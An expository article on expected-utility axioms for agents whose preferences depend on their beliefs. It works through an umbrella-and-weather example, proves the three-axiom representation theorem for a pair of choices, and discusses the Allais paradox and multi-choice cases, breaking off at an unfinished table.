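# Expected-utility axioms for agents whose preferences depend on their beliefs

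## Choices, states, beliefs and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. Each possible result of an option has a number, its utility. The agent weights each utility by the probability it gives to that result and prefers the option with the highest weighted average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats this as the orthodox normative theory, a standard for reasonable preferences rather than a description of how people actually choose.

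Mathematicians and economists usually defend the weighted average indirectly. They state conditions on preferences, called axioms, and prove that an agent whose preferences meet them ranks its options as if it were computing expected utilities. The content of the axioms depends on what the agent ranks and where its probabilities come from. In the best-known versions, the probabilities are either part of what the agent ranks or inferred by the theorist from the ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001), in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, instead took the agent's belief as an input and asked for a ranking at every belief the agent might hold.

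### The umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the subject with someone who is planning a long walk and has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose the day may be dry, rainy or snowy. The walker's *choices* (often called acts in the literature) are the finitely many options available to her, here taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. The *states* are the finitely many ways the world might be that she does not control, here the three kinds of weather. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the states, here three nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word, since each belief covers all the states at once.

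A new forecast changes the walker's belief, and her preference may change with it. A *conditional preference relation* is a rule that assigns to every belief p a preference ranking of the choices. Perea (2025), in *Decision Problems*, makes it the main building block of the theory of one-person decisions. At each belief the ranking must be complete, so that for any two choices the agent prefers one or is indifferent. It must also be transitive, so that if a is at least as good as b and b at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. Transitivity holds automatically when there are only two choices. Completeness is disputed, since many philosophers hold that an agent can reasonably have no view on how two very different options compare.

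So far nothing connects the ranking at one belief with the ranking at another. A walker who takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaves it at 40 and takes it again at 50 has a perfectly good conditional preference relation, if an odd one. Expected utility supplies a connection. An *expected-utility representation* is a table of numbers u(choice, state) such that, for every belief p and every two choices a and b, the agent prefers a to b at p exactly when

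Σₛ p(s) u(a, s) > Σₛ p(s) u(b, s),

where the sum runs over all the states s. If the two sums are equal, the agent is indifferent. For the walker the table might look like this:

| | dry | rain | snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the umbrella | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| leave it | 5 | 0 | 3 |

An umbrella is a nuisance on a dry day, a great help in rain, and slightly more trouble than it is worth in snow. If the walker gives dry weather a probability of 0.5, rain 0.3 and snow 0.2, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.8 and leaving it has 2.5 + 0 + 0.6 = 3.1, so she leaves it. If she instead gives dry weather 0.3 and rain 0.5, the expected utility of taking it is still 2.8 but that of leaving it falls to 2.1, so she takes it.

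Subtracting the lower row from the upper gives −2 for dry, 3 for rain and −1 for snow, so she prefers to take the umbrella whenever 3p(rain) is greater than 2p(dry) + p(snow). The chance of rain has to exceed 40 per cent if she is sure it will not snow, but only 25 per cent if she is sure it will not be dry. At a 30 per cent chance of rain, she could therefore prefer either choice, depending on how the other 70 per cent is split between dry and snow.

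Six numbers thus fix the ranking at infinitely many beliefs, but they contain more information than the preferences do. Suppose the walker loathes snow, and both entries in the snow column drop by 10. At each belief, both expected utilities fall by the same amount, so no ranking changes. Doubling every entry also leaves the rankings unchanged. The rankings depend only on the difference between the two entries in each column, relative to the differences in the other columns. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea (2025) interprets such a difference as a *preference intensity*, which is how strongly the agent prefers one choice to the other when it is certain of that state. (He assumes that no choice is weakly dominated, meaning that no other choice is at least as good at every belief and better at some.) Under expected utility, the intensity at a less certain belief is the probability-weighted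 average of these differences, so it varies linearly with the belief.

Plenty of sensible-looking rules have no such table. Take a walker who simply prepares for the likeliest weather. She strictly prefers the umbrella when rain is more probable than either alternative, strictly prefers to leave it when something else is more probable than rain, and is indifferent when rain ties for first place. Suppose a table did represent her, and write D(s) for the difference between its two entries in state s. She is indifferent when dry and rain have probability one half each, so D(dry) + D(rain) = 0. She is also indifferent when rain and snow have one half each, so D(rain) + D(snow) = 0. Now consider the belief halfway between these two, with dry at a quarter, rain at a half and snow at a quarter. The expected difference there is

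¼D(dry) + ½D(rain) + ¼D(snow) = ¼[D(dry) + D(rain)] + ¼[D(rain) + D(snow)] = 0.

Any table that fits her preferences at the first two beliefs implies that she is indifferent at the third. But rain is the single most likely state at the third belief, and she strictly prefers the umbrella, so no table fits her preferences at all three.

A rule like hers may be unwise, but it is still a conditional preference relation, and theorists study relations without an expected-utility representation. For instance, *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility* (2025) includes a proof that, in this framework, such preferences can be compatible with dynamic consistency, which roughly means still wanting to carry out a plan once it is under way.

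### Two older frameworks

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, had the agent rank lotteries. A lottery is a list of prizes with a stated probability for each, and a prize may itself be a ticket for another lottery. Their theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
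- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B as one prize in a lottery, with all the probabilities and other prizes left alone, does not make the lottery worse.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some assignment of utilities to prizes represents its ranking by expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is arbitrary, as with temperature scales. A background assumption is that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts this as a fifth axiom, Reduction. One common argument for obeying the axioms appeals to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent with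 what it started with but less money.

The continuity axiom also makes the utilities measurable. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

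Probabilities appear in this framework too, but as part of the objects the agent ranks, so the agent has many more comparisons to make. For example, it has to say whether a walk without an umbrella at a 10 per cent chance of rain is better than a walk with one at 60 per cent. A conditional preference relation ranks taking the umbrella against leaving it at each belief, but never ranks a choice at one belief against a choice at another. This is why the walker's dislike of snow could drop out of her table, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern would find it straight away by offering her a lottery between a snowy walk and a dry one.

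Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), dropped the stated probabilities. His agent ranks acts once, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, it determines both a utility function over outcomes and a unique probability distribution over states, which Savage took to be the agent's belief. For example, if the walker can stake a prize on either rain or snow and chooses rain, she presumably thinks rain more likely. This inference requires the prize to be worth the same to her in both states. Warm gloves would be a poor prize, since she might stake them on snow merely because she would want them if it snowed. Savage therefore has an axiom requiring that the ranking of outcomes not depend on the state in which they occur.

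He also needs a great many acts, because his agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If each of the six cells in the umbrella table counts as a separate outcome, there are 6³ = 216 ways to assign them to the three kinds of weather. The walker can perform only two of these. One of the other 214 gives her a miserable wet stroll in all weather, even when it is dry. The encyclopedia's entry gives a similar example and points out that nobody could choose such an act even in principle.

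Gilboa and Schmeidler do without the impossible acts. The walker has to rank only the two things she can do, but she has to rank them at every belief, including many she will never hold. Someone who thinks preferences are just observed choices will find this hard to accept, since at any moment an observer can see at most what she chooses at the belief she actually has. This requirement is easier to accept on the more common philosophical view that a preference is a judgement that explains choices. Most people can say what they would do with their umbrella if the forecast were different, and probably find that easier than ranking a wet stroll on a dry day.

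### Why games need a ranking at every belief

Gilboa and Schmeidler published their derivation in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2003, and their framework is especially useful for studying games. In a game, a player's choices are her own strategies, and the states are the combinations of strategies that her opponents might play. Much of game theory holds the player's utilities fixed and varies her belief about the opponents. For example, a reasonable player could pick a certain strategy if there is some belief at which no other strategy is better. An equilibrium analysis may settle on one belief, but only after considering others. Savage's single ranking comes with a single belief. A theorist can combine the utilities from that ranking with other probabilities, but this assumes that the same utilities would determine the player's rankings at those other beliefs, which the axioms in Gilboa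 and Schmeidler's framework have to establish.

Their second reason concerns where the utilities come from. Two dollars that a greedy partner leaves a player may be worth less to her than two dollars from a slot machine, so utilities for money measured with lotteries may not apply in the game. A table of utilities derived from her preferences in the game itself will, as Gilboa and Schmeidler stress, include the psychological and social effects of getting an outcome in that game.

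Perea gives an extreme example. You are arguing with your friend Barbara and have decided to leave the room. You would like to slam the door on your way out if you think she would have started shouting had you stayed, but close it quietly if you think she would have stayed calm. Because you leave, she does neither, so slamming the door leads to the same visible events in both cases. A utility function over visible events must therefore assign both cases the same utility. A table over choices and states has a separate cell for each case, because what Barbara would have done is part of her strategy and so part of the state.

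The framework does not determine which axioms to impose. Perea (2025), in *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity*, keeps the framework but replaces Gilboa and Schmeidler's central axiom, diversity, on the ground that it rules out many natural cases.

### Two ways for a preference to depend on a belief

In this framework, any agent's preferences may depend on its beliefs, in two different ways. A walker who takes her umbrella because the forecast has worsened shows *instrumental belief dependence*. Her ranking changes only because her belief bears on which choice is likely to turn out better. If she were told what the weather would be, her earlier belief would no longer affect her ranking.

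Now suppose that she is anxious, has left the umbrella at home, and spends three hours watching the clouds because she thinks rain quite likely. It stays dry, but her walk is still worse than it would have been had she thought rain unlikely, even though the choice and the weather would have been the same. This is *intrinsic belief dependence*, meaning that she dislikes holding the belief, apart from what it implies about whether she will get wet. One way to distinguish this from the first walker's case is to fix both the choice and the state and ask whether the agent still cares what it believed, which the first walker does not.

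*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a related case, in which a lottery pays at least £1,000 on 99 of the 100 balls in an urn and nothing on the last one. Someone who draws that ball gets nothing and is also frustrated. Getting nothing is much less frustrating in a lottery where the chance of it was 81 per cent. How bad it is to receive nothing depends on how probable something better had seemed. The urn fixes the probabilities for each lottery, so one can describe the prize as "£0 and considerable frustration", whereas the anxious walker's dread changes whenever the forecast does.

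Expected utility accommodates instrumental dependence only when beliefs serve as weights on the entries in the table, which stay fixed as the weights change. It does not cover the walker who prepares for the likeliest weather, even though she cares about her belief only as a guide to the weather. The anxious walker raises a different difficulty. Each cell in the table holds a single value, but the value to her of a dry walk without an umbrella falls as the probability of rain rises.

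Some other table of fixed numbers might still fit her, since a representation only has to reproduce her rankings at every belief. To find out, we need to know exactly what conditions rankings must meet to fit such a table. The simplest case is a pair of choices.

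## The three axioms for a pair of choices

At any given belief, an agent comparing two choices a and b either prefers a, prefers b, or is indifferent. Its conditional preference relation maps each belief to one of these three responses. With three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and each edge contains the beliefs that rule one state out. A new forecast moves the agent from one point of the triangle to another. With four states, the possible beliefs fill a tetrahedron, and the general name for these shapes is a *simplex*.

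If a table of utilities represents the agent, the map has a very simple pattern. Only the differences between the two rows of the table matter, so write d(s) for u(a, s) − u(b, s), and

d(p) = Σₛ p(s) d(s)

for the average difference at the belief p. The agent prefers a wherever d(p) is positive, prefers b wherever it is negative, and is indifferent wherever it is zero. In the triangle, if both preferences occur, a straight line of indifference separates the beliefs at which the agent prefers a from those at which it prefers b. The axioms for a pair describe this pattern without mentioning any numbers.

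### The axioms

A mixture of two beliefs p and q is a belief of the form (1 − λ)p + λq, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. It lies on the straight line from p to q, and it lies strictly between them if λ is neither 0 nor 1. For example, a walker who hears two conflicting forecasts, and thinks each equally likely to be the right one, holds the belief halfway between them. The axioms are:

- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers a to b at p, and b to a at q, then it is indifferent at some belief strictly between p and q.
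- Preservation of indifference: if the agent is indifferent between a and b at both p and q, then it is indifferent at every mixture of p and q.
- Preservation of strict preference: if the agent finds a at least as good as b at p, and strictly prefers a at q, then it strictly prefers a at every belief strictly between p and q. The same holds with a and b swapped.

The two preservation axioms have a simple rationale. Suppose the walker would not mind whether she took her umbrella if she trusted one forecaster, but would want it if she trusted the other, and she does not know which of them is right. Taking the umbrella is then better if the second forecaster is right and no worse if the first is, so it seems she should take it. This reasoning assumes that being unsure which forecast to trust is neither good nor bad in itself.

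Continuity is more of a technical condition. It rules out a preference that flips from a to b without passing through a point where the two are equally good.

### Two questions about an umbrella

Suppose a walker wants an umbrella even more in snow than in rain, unlike the earlier walker, who found it slightly more trouble than it was worth. The new walker would leave it at home if she were certain of a dry day, and take it if she were certain of rain or of snow. Let a be taking the umbrella and b be leaving it.

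Suppose she is indifferent when she gives rain a probability of 20 per cent and dry weather 80 per cent. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so we can set d(dry) = −1. Indifference then requires 0.2 × d(rain) − 0.8 = 0, which gives d(rain) = 4. If she is also indifferent at 10 per cent snow and 90 per cent dry, then 0.1 × d(snow) − 0.9 = 0, so d(snow) = 9.

If any table fits her, those two answers determine what she should prefer at every other belief. At 10 per cent rain, 5 per cent snow and 85 per cent dry, the average difference is 0.4 + 0.45 − 0.85 = 0, so she must be indifferent again. This also follows from preservation of indifference, because the new belief is exactly halfway between the two at which she said she was indifferent. If she strictly preferred the umbrella there, no table would fit her. At 10 per cent rain, 10 per cent snow and 80 per cent dry, the average difference is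 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.5, so she should take the umbrella.

This calculation started from the assumption that a table exists. The theorem for pairs supplies the missing guarantee.

### The theorem and its proof

If an agent can compare a and b at every belief, its preferences between them have an expected-utility representation exactly when they satisfy continuity, preservation of indifference and preservation of strict preference.

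One direction is short. If a table exists, the average difference changes at a constant rate along any straight line of beliefs, because

d((1 − λ)p + λq) = (1 − λ)d(p) + λd(q).

If d is positive at one end of the line and negative at the other, it is zero somewhere strictly between, which gives continuity. If it is zero at both ends, it is zero everywhere on the line, which gives preservation of indifference. If it is zero or more at one end and positive at the other, it is positive everywhere strictly between, which gives preservation of strict preference.

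The other direction is harder because we have to build the numbers d(s) from the preferences. We start with the corners of the simplex. We call a state an a-state if the agent strictly prefers a when certain of that state, a b-state if it strictly prefers b, and a neutral state if it is indifferent.

If there are no b-states, we can set d(s) = 1 for every a-state and d(s) = 0 for every neutral state. To check that this works, we can build any belief by mixing in one state at a time, starting with the neutral ones. While all the states are neutral, preservation of indifference keeps the agent indifferent. Once an a-state enters with positive probability, preservation of strict preference makes the agent strictly prefer a, and the preference stays strict as more a-states are added. So the agent strictly prefers a exactly when its belief gives some a-state positive probability, which is exactly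 when d(p) is positive. If there are no a-states, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

**Indifference points on the edges.** Now suppose there is at least one a-state and at least one b-state. Take an a-state s and a b-state t, and look at the edge between them, where the agent gives probability only to s and t. Continuity provides a point of indifference somewhere on this edge. There can only be one, because preservation of strict preference makes the agent strictly prefer a everywhere between that point and certainty of s, and strictly prefer b everywhere between it and certainty of t. If the probability of s at the indifference point is π, any table that fits must satisfy π d(s) + (1 − π) d(t) = 0, or

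d(s) / −d(t) = (1 − π) / π.

Each edge of this kind fixes one ratio. To get the values of d, choose one b-state t₀ and set d(t₀) = −1. The edges from t₀ to the a-states then determine d for every a-state. Next, choose one a-state s₀. The edges from s₀ to the remaining b-states determine d for those states. For neutral states, d is 0.

In the umbrella example, dry weather is the only b-state, so this procedure uses every relevant edge. If there are at least two a-states and at least two b-states, it leaves some of these edges unused. The agent also has an indifference point on each unused edge, and nothing so far guarantees that it matches the point implied by the numbers.

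**Crossing diagonals.** Suppose the walker also thinks a gale is possible, which would turn her umbrella inside out, and is indifferent at 60 per cent rain and 40 per cent gale. Since d(rain) = 4, d(gale) must be −6. On the remaining edge, between snow and gale, the numbers imply indifference at 40 per cent snow and 60 per cent gale, since 0.4 × 9 = 0.6 × 6. Call this belief x. We need to show that she really is indifferent at x.

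Imagine that the weather depends on a ball drawn from an urn with 55 balls, of which 36 stand for dry weather, 9 for rain, 6 for a gale and 4 for snow. There are two useful ways to sort these balls into a pair of piles:

| Sorting | One pile | Other pile |
|---|---|---|
| snow with dry | 4 snow, 36 dry (10% snow) | 9 rain, 6 gale (60% rain) |
| rain with dry | 9 rain, 36 dry (20% rain) | 4 snow, 6 gale (40% snow) |

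When snow goes with dry, the walker would be indifferent whichever pile she knew the ball came from. Her belief about the whole urn is a mixture of the beliefs she would have in those two cases, so by preservation of indifference she is also indifferent about the whole urn.

When rain goes with dry, her belief about the urn lies strictly between x and 20 per cent rain, a belief at which she is indifferent. If at x she strictly preferred taking the umbrella, preservation of strict preference would make her strictly prefer taking it for the whole urn. Likewise, if at x she strictly preferred leaving it, she would strictly prefer leaving it for the whole urn. She has neither strict preference for the whole urn, so by completeness she is indifferent at x.

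The four indifference points are the corners of a flat four-sided figure inside the tetrahedron. Each way of sorting the balls corresponds to one of its diagonals, and the urn is the point where the diagonals cross. The numbers of balls are proportional to 1/|d(s)|, here 1, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/9. The same rule works for any two a-states and any two b-states, because it gives every pair of an a-state and a b-state the ratio at which the agent should be indifferent between a and b. We can therefore repeat the argument for every remaining edge, with s₀ and t₀ as the other two states.

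We can break up any other belief p with d(p) = 0 into indifference points. We pick an a-state and a b-state that both have positive probability, and set aside as much of their probability as possible in the ratio at which the agent is indifferent on the edge between them. This uses up at least one of the two states. The contributions of the remaining states to the average still cancel out, so if an a-state is left, a b-state must be left too, and we can repeat the step. After finitely many steps, only neutral states can remain. So p is a mixture of beliefs at which the agent is indifferent, and repeated use of preservation of indifference shows that the agent is indifferent at p.

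Suppose d(p) is positive but the agent does not strictly prefer a. By completeness, it finds b at least as good at p. Let t be any b-state. Along the straight line from p to certainty of t, the average difference begins positive and ends negative, so it is zero at some belief z strictly between them. We have just seen that the agent is indifferent at z. But it finds b at least as good at p and strictly prefers b when certain of t, so preservation of strict preference makes it strictly prefer b at z. This contradicts its indifference there, so the agent strictly prefers a at p. The same argument with an a-state in place of t covers the case where d(p) is negative.

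The numbers d(s) therefore give the right preference at every belief. Setting u(a, s) = d(s) and u(b, s) = 0 gives a table, which completes the proof.

The proof uses completeness at each step where the lack of one strict preference implies that the agent is indifferent or has the opposite strict preference. Without completeness the theorem is false. An agent that cannot compare a and b at any belief satisfies all three axioms trivially, because each axiom applies only when the agent has certain preferences and this agent has none, but no table represents it.

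### No axiom is redundant

The three axioms together are equivalent to having a table, and two states are enough to show that a shorter list would not suffice. Let p be the probability of rain, with dry weather as the only alternative.

Suppose a walker leaves her umbrella at home whenever p is below 1 and takes it only when rain is certain. She violates continuity, since her preference flips at p = 1 without any point of indifference. She satisfies preservation of indifference trivially, because she is never indifferent. She also satisfies preservation of strict preference, because she prefers leaving the umbrella at every value between any two values of p below 1, and prefers taking it only at the single point p = 1. She can be seen as giving absolute priority to her convenience on a dry day and considering rain only to break a tie. Such a ranking is called lexicographic, after the way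 a dictionary orders words. In *Expected Utility*, Ozbek uses a lexicographic ranking of lotteries to show that von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom also needs a continuity axiom.

A walker violates only preservation of indifference if she is indifferent at p = 0 and p = 1 but prefers taking the umbrella everywhere in between, perhaps because it reassures her when she is unsure. Continuity holds trivially because she never prefers leaving the umbrella. Preservation of strict preference holds because any belief strictly between two others has p strictly between 0 and 1, where she strictly prefers taking it. But a table that made her indifferent at both ends would have d(dry) = d(rain) = 0, which would make her indifferent everywhere.

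Finally, consider a walker who prefers leaving the umbrella when p is below 0.2, prefers taking it when p is above 0.3, and is indifferent from 0.2 to 0.3 inclusive. Continuity holds because her preference passes through indifference between one choice and the other. Preservation of indifference holds because any mixture of two beliefs in the indifference band is also in the band. But she is indifferent at 0.2 and strictly prefers taking the umbrella at 0.4, so preservation of strict preference requires her to strictly prefer taking it at 0.25, where she is in fact indifferent. A table cannot produce such a band because d(p) is linear in p, so it cannot stay at zero and then rise.

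If she had no view in the band, instead of being indifferent there, she would satisfy preservation of strict preference but violate completeness. She would also violate continuity, which requires a point of indifference.

### When preservation of indifference comes for free

The walker who violated only preservation of indifference never preferred to leave her umbrella at home. Every such example is one-sided in this way. A preference *reverses* if the agent strictly prefers a at some belief and strictly prefers b at another. If the preference reverses, continuity and preservation of strict preference together imply preservation of indifference.

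To prove this, suppose the agent is indifferent at p and at q but strictly prefers a at some mixture r = (1 − μ)p + μq. Since the preference reverses, there is a belief z at which it strictly prefers b. By continuity, it is indifferent at some belief m strictly between r and z, say m = (1 − λ)r + λz. Now go the same fraction λ of the way from p to z and from q to z:

p′ = (1 − λ)p + λz, and q′ = (1 − λ)q + λz.

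The agent is indifferent at p and q and strictly prefers b at z, so by preservation of strict preference it strictly prefers b at both p′ and q′. But m = (1 − μ)p′ + μq′ lies strictly between p′ and q′, so the agent must also strictly prefer b at m, which contradicts its indifference there. If it strictly prefers b at r instead, the same proof works with a and b swapped.

The walker who simply prepares for the likeliest weather can, as shown earlier, be indifferent at two beliefs but not halfway between them. Her preference also reverses, so she must violate at least one other axiom. She satisfies continuity, because the gap between the probability of rain and that of its nearest rival changes gradually along any line of beliefs and has to pass through zero before her preference can reverse. So she must violate preservation of strict preference. For example, she leaves the umbrella if dry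 has probability 1/2, rain 1/3 and snow 1/6, because dry is the likeliest. She also leaves it if dry has probability 1/6, rain 1/3 and snow 1/2, because snow is the likeliest. Halfway between these beliefs, all three have probability 1/3, so rain ties for first place and she is indifferent.

As Perea summarises it, Gilboa and Schmeidler's diversity axiom requires a belief for every strict ordering of up to four choices. A pair of choices has only two strict orderings, so for a pair the axiom requires only a reversal. Anyone who accepts diversity for a pair can therefore drop preservation of indifference from the list of axioms.

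### What the preferences reveal about intensity

A reversal also makes the differences that represent the agent unique up to a positive multiple. Every edge between an a-state and a b-state fixes the ratio between their values of d, and we can compare any two a-states through a b-state that they share. Neutral states must have d(s) = 0. Setting d(dry) = −1 for the walker therefore only chose a unit, and d(snow)/d(rain) = 9/4 in every table that fits her.

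If the preference never reverses, the utility differences are much less constrained. Suppose a walker prefers to take her umbrella in all weathers because it doubles as a walking stick. Differences of 1, 1 and 1 for dry, rain and snow represent her preferences, and so do 0.01, 50 and 7, or any other positive numbers. We therefore can't infer from her preferences between the two choices whether she wants the umbrella more in rain than in snow. In general, the agent's preferences then determine only which differences are zero and the common sign of the rest. This is why Perea excludes weakly dominated choices when he interprets utility differences as preference intensities. For a pair of choices, his condition holds only if the preference reverses or if the agent is indifferent under every belief, and indifference under every belief makes every difference zero.

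When there is a reversal, we can compare intensities at two beliefs p and q without writing down a table. We start from a belief at which the agent is indifferent and every state has positive probability. There always is one, for example the average of all the indifference points on the edges and all the neutral corners. We then add a small positive multiple ε of p − q. Because every state started with positive probability, subtracting a little of q doesn't make any probability negative. The average difference is zero at the starting belief, so at the new belief it is ε(d(p) − d(q)). If the agent is still indifferent, its preference for a has the same intensity at p as at q. If it now strictly prefers a, the intensity is greater at p.

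For the walker with d(dry) = −1, d(rain) = 4 and d(snow) = 9, let p be half rain and half dry, and let q be a quarter snow and three quarters dry. Suppose she starts at 10 per cent rain, 5 per cent snow and 85 per cent dry, where she is indifferent. Adding a tenth of p − q moves her to 15 per cent rain, 2.5 per cent snow and 82.5 per cent dry. She is still indifferent, since 0.6 + 0.225 − 0.825 = 0. She therefore wants the umbrella equally strongly at p and at q, which matches the table, since d(p) = d(q) = 1.5.

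In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea uses the same kind of shift in a proof about players who care only about the probabilities of consequences. If two beliefs give each of two strategies the same probabilities of consequences, the shift makes no difference to such a player, so the player stays indifferent. The utility difference between the strategies is therefore the same at both beliefs.

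### Mixing beliefs and mixing options

The preservation axioms resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, since both concern what happens to a preference under mixing. They mix different things. Independence mixes each of two lotteries with the same third one, so the agent ends up comparing two new options. In the axioms for a pair, the agent compares the same a and b throughout, and only its belief changes. (Independence was only implicit in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own theorem. Ozbek credits the first explicit statements to Marschak, Nash and Malinvaud.)

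Independence is the stronger requirement. To see this, suppose a walker can rank all lotteries over the cells of her umbrella table. Write Aₚ for the lottery she faces if she takes the umbrella at belief p, and Bₚ for the one she faces if she leaves it. Suppose she is indifferent between Aₚ and Bₚ, and also between A_q and B_q. Applying independence twice gives

½Aₚ + ½A_q ∼ ½Bₚ + ½A_q ∼ ½Bₚ + ½B_q,

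where ∼ means that she is indifferent. If she cares only about the overall probabilities, the lotteries at the two ends are just taking the umbrella and leaving it at the belief halfway between p and q. So she satisfies preservation of indifference for that mixture, and other weights work in the same way.

The lottery in the middle amounts to tossing a coin, then leaving the umbrella at home with forecast p if it lands heads and taking it with forecast q if it lands tails. A walker who has to pack before she learns how the coin landed cannot choose this lottery, and a conditional preference relation never ranks it. The axioms for a pair therefore have to assume directly what independence allows one to derive using this lottery. They also permit some violations of independence. If someone violates it only in how she ranks a choice at one belief against a choice at another, her preferences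 between a and b at each belief can still satisfy all three axioms.

The continuity axioms differ in a similar way. Ozbek's version for lotteries, Archimedean continuity, requires that if lottery L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse. No lottery can be so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it settles how the mixture compares with M. Continuity for a pair involves no third option, and requires the agent to be indifferent between the two at some point on the way from one belief to another.

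In the theory of lotteries, a stronger continuity axiom makes it possible to assume less independence. Ozbek describes how Herstein and Milnor strengthened continuity and assumed independence only for indifferent lotteries and only for fifty-fifty mixtures. Something similar works for beliefs. Suppose that whenever a is at least as good as b at a series of beliefs that approach some limit, a is at least as good at the limit too, and that the same holds with a and b swapped. Then it is enough to assume the two preservation axioms for halfway mixtures. Repeated halving gets as close as one likes to any other mixture, so the limit condition extends the axiom for indifference to all mixtures. For strict preference, this argument shows only that a is at least as good as b at the remaining mixtures. But each of these is also halfway between a belief at which a is at least as good and one at which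 the agent strictly prefers a, so the agent strictly prefers a there too. Someone testing the preservation axioms on real people could then ask only about fifty-fifty mixtures.

Although they are weaker than independence, the axioms for a pair still rule out its most famous violation. Ozbek traces the experimental criticism of expected utility back to Maurice Allais. In Allais's well-known example, many people prefer a million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Discussions of the example usually involve four lotteries. It fits into a single pair of choices if the prize (in millions) depends on the colour of a ball:

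| | black | red | white | grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| risky | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Let black have a probability of 1 per cent and red 10 per cent. If the other 89 per cent is on white, the agent faces the choice that includes a million for certain. If it is on grey, the agent faces the choice between an 11 per cent and a 10 per cent chance. The typical subject chooses the safe option in the first case and the risky option in the second.

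We assume that she is indifferent when she is certain of white or certain of grey, since the two choices then pay the same. Suppose she instead knows that the ball is black or red, with red ten times as likely. If she then strictly prefers safe, by preservation of strict preference she must choose safe even when the 89 per cent is on grey. If she strictly prefers risky, by the same axiom she must choose risky even when the 89 per cent is on white. If she is indifferent, by preservation of indifference she must be indifferent in both cases. None of these fits what she chose, so under this assumption no table of fixed utilities represents her.

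## Three or more choices

An agent with three choices has three pairs to compare, and an agent with four has six. If the agent's preferences within each pair satisfy the axioms for two choices, each pair has its own small table, but these tables may not combine into a single table for all the choices.

Let d(a, b) now stand for the utility of a minus the utility of b, which is a number at each belief. If a single table covers a, b and c, then at every belief

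d(a, c) = d(a, b) + d(b, c),

because the utility of b cancels out. The theorem for pairs supplies all three differences, but each comes with an arbitrary unit, so we may multiply each by a positive factor to make the equation hold. One of the factors only sets the common unit, which leaves two to adjust. With two states there are two equations for these two unknowns. With more states there are more equations than unknowns, and something in the preferences has to make the equations agree.

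### When transitivity is enough

For the walker in the earlier example, the difference between umbrella and nothing is −1 in dry weather, 4 in rain and 9 in snow. She now has a third option, snow boots, which she prefers to nothing exactly when the chance of snow is above 5 per cent. Differences of −1, −1 and 19 between boots and nothing represent that preference.

In the triangle of beliefs, the two lines of indifference cross where the chance of dry weather is 85 per cent, rain 10 per cent and snow 5 per cent. At that belief she is indifferent between umbrella and nothing, and between boots and nothing. By transitivity she is also indifferent between umbrella and boots, so the third line of indifference must pass through the same point.

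This works in general. Suppose the beliefs at which a and b tie cross the beliefs at which b and c tie, at some point where every state has positive probability. Transitivity makes the agent indifferent between a and c wherever both ties hold. So d(a, c) is zero wherever d(a, b) and d(b, c) are both zero, and a linear function with that property must be a weighted sum of the other two:

d(a, c) = x d(a, b) + y d(b, c).

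The weights x and y are positive. From the crossing point, we can move slightly to a belief at which b and c still tie but the agent prefers a to b. By transitivity, the agent also prefers a to c, so x is positive. The same reasoning applies to y. If we rescale by x and y, the differences add up.

### When it is not

Suppose a heavy coat replaces the boots. If snow is ruled out, the walker is indifferent between coat and umbrella at a 60 per cent chance of rain. If rain is ruled out, she is indifferent between them at a 50 per cent chance of snow. Her indifference line between coat and umbrella joins those two points. Her line between umbrella and nothing joins the points for a 20 per cent chance of rain without snow and a 10 per cent chance of snow without rain, and the two lines do not meet inside the triangle.

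There is therefore no belief at which transitivity forces coat and nothing to tie. All it requires is that their line of indifference run somewhere between the other two. Suppose she prefers the coat to nothing exactly when the chance of dry weather is below 60 per cent. As dry weather becomes less likely, her ranking goes through four stages:

1. nothing, umbrella, coat
2. umbrella, nothing, coat
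3. umbrella, coat, nothing
4. coat, umbrella, nothing

Each of these is a valid ranking, and each pair satisfies the axioms for a pair, but no table represents her preferences. The difference between coat and umbrella must be −3k, 2k and 3k in dry weather, rain and snow, for some positive k. Adding the difference between umbrella and nothing gives −1 − 3k, 4 + 2k and 9 + 3k for coat against nothing. She is indifferent between coat and nothing at 40 per cent rain and 60 per cent dry, which requires k = 1. The differences are then −4, 6 and 12, so with no chance of rain she should be indifferent between coat and nothing at 25 per cent snow, but she is indifferent at 40 per cent.

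If we extend the lines for the first two pairs beyond the triangle, they cross at 30 per cent dry, 120 per cent rain and −50 per cent snow. A third line that fits a table must also pass through that point. Nobody can hold such a belief, so transitivity does not apply there.

### Four choices and two states

With only two states, transitivity does guarantee that three choices fit together. A fourth choice brings the problem back. Suppose it will either rain, with probability p, or stay dry, and the walker can also wear full waterproofs:

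| | dry | rain | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
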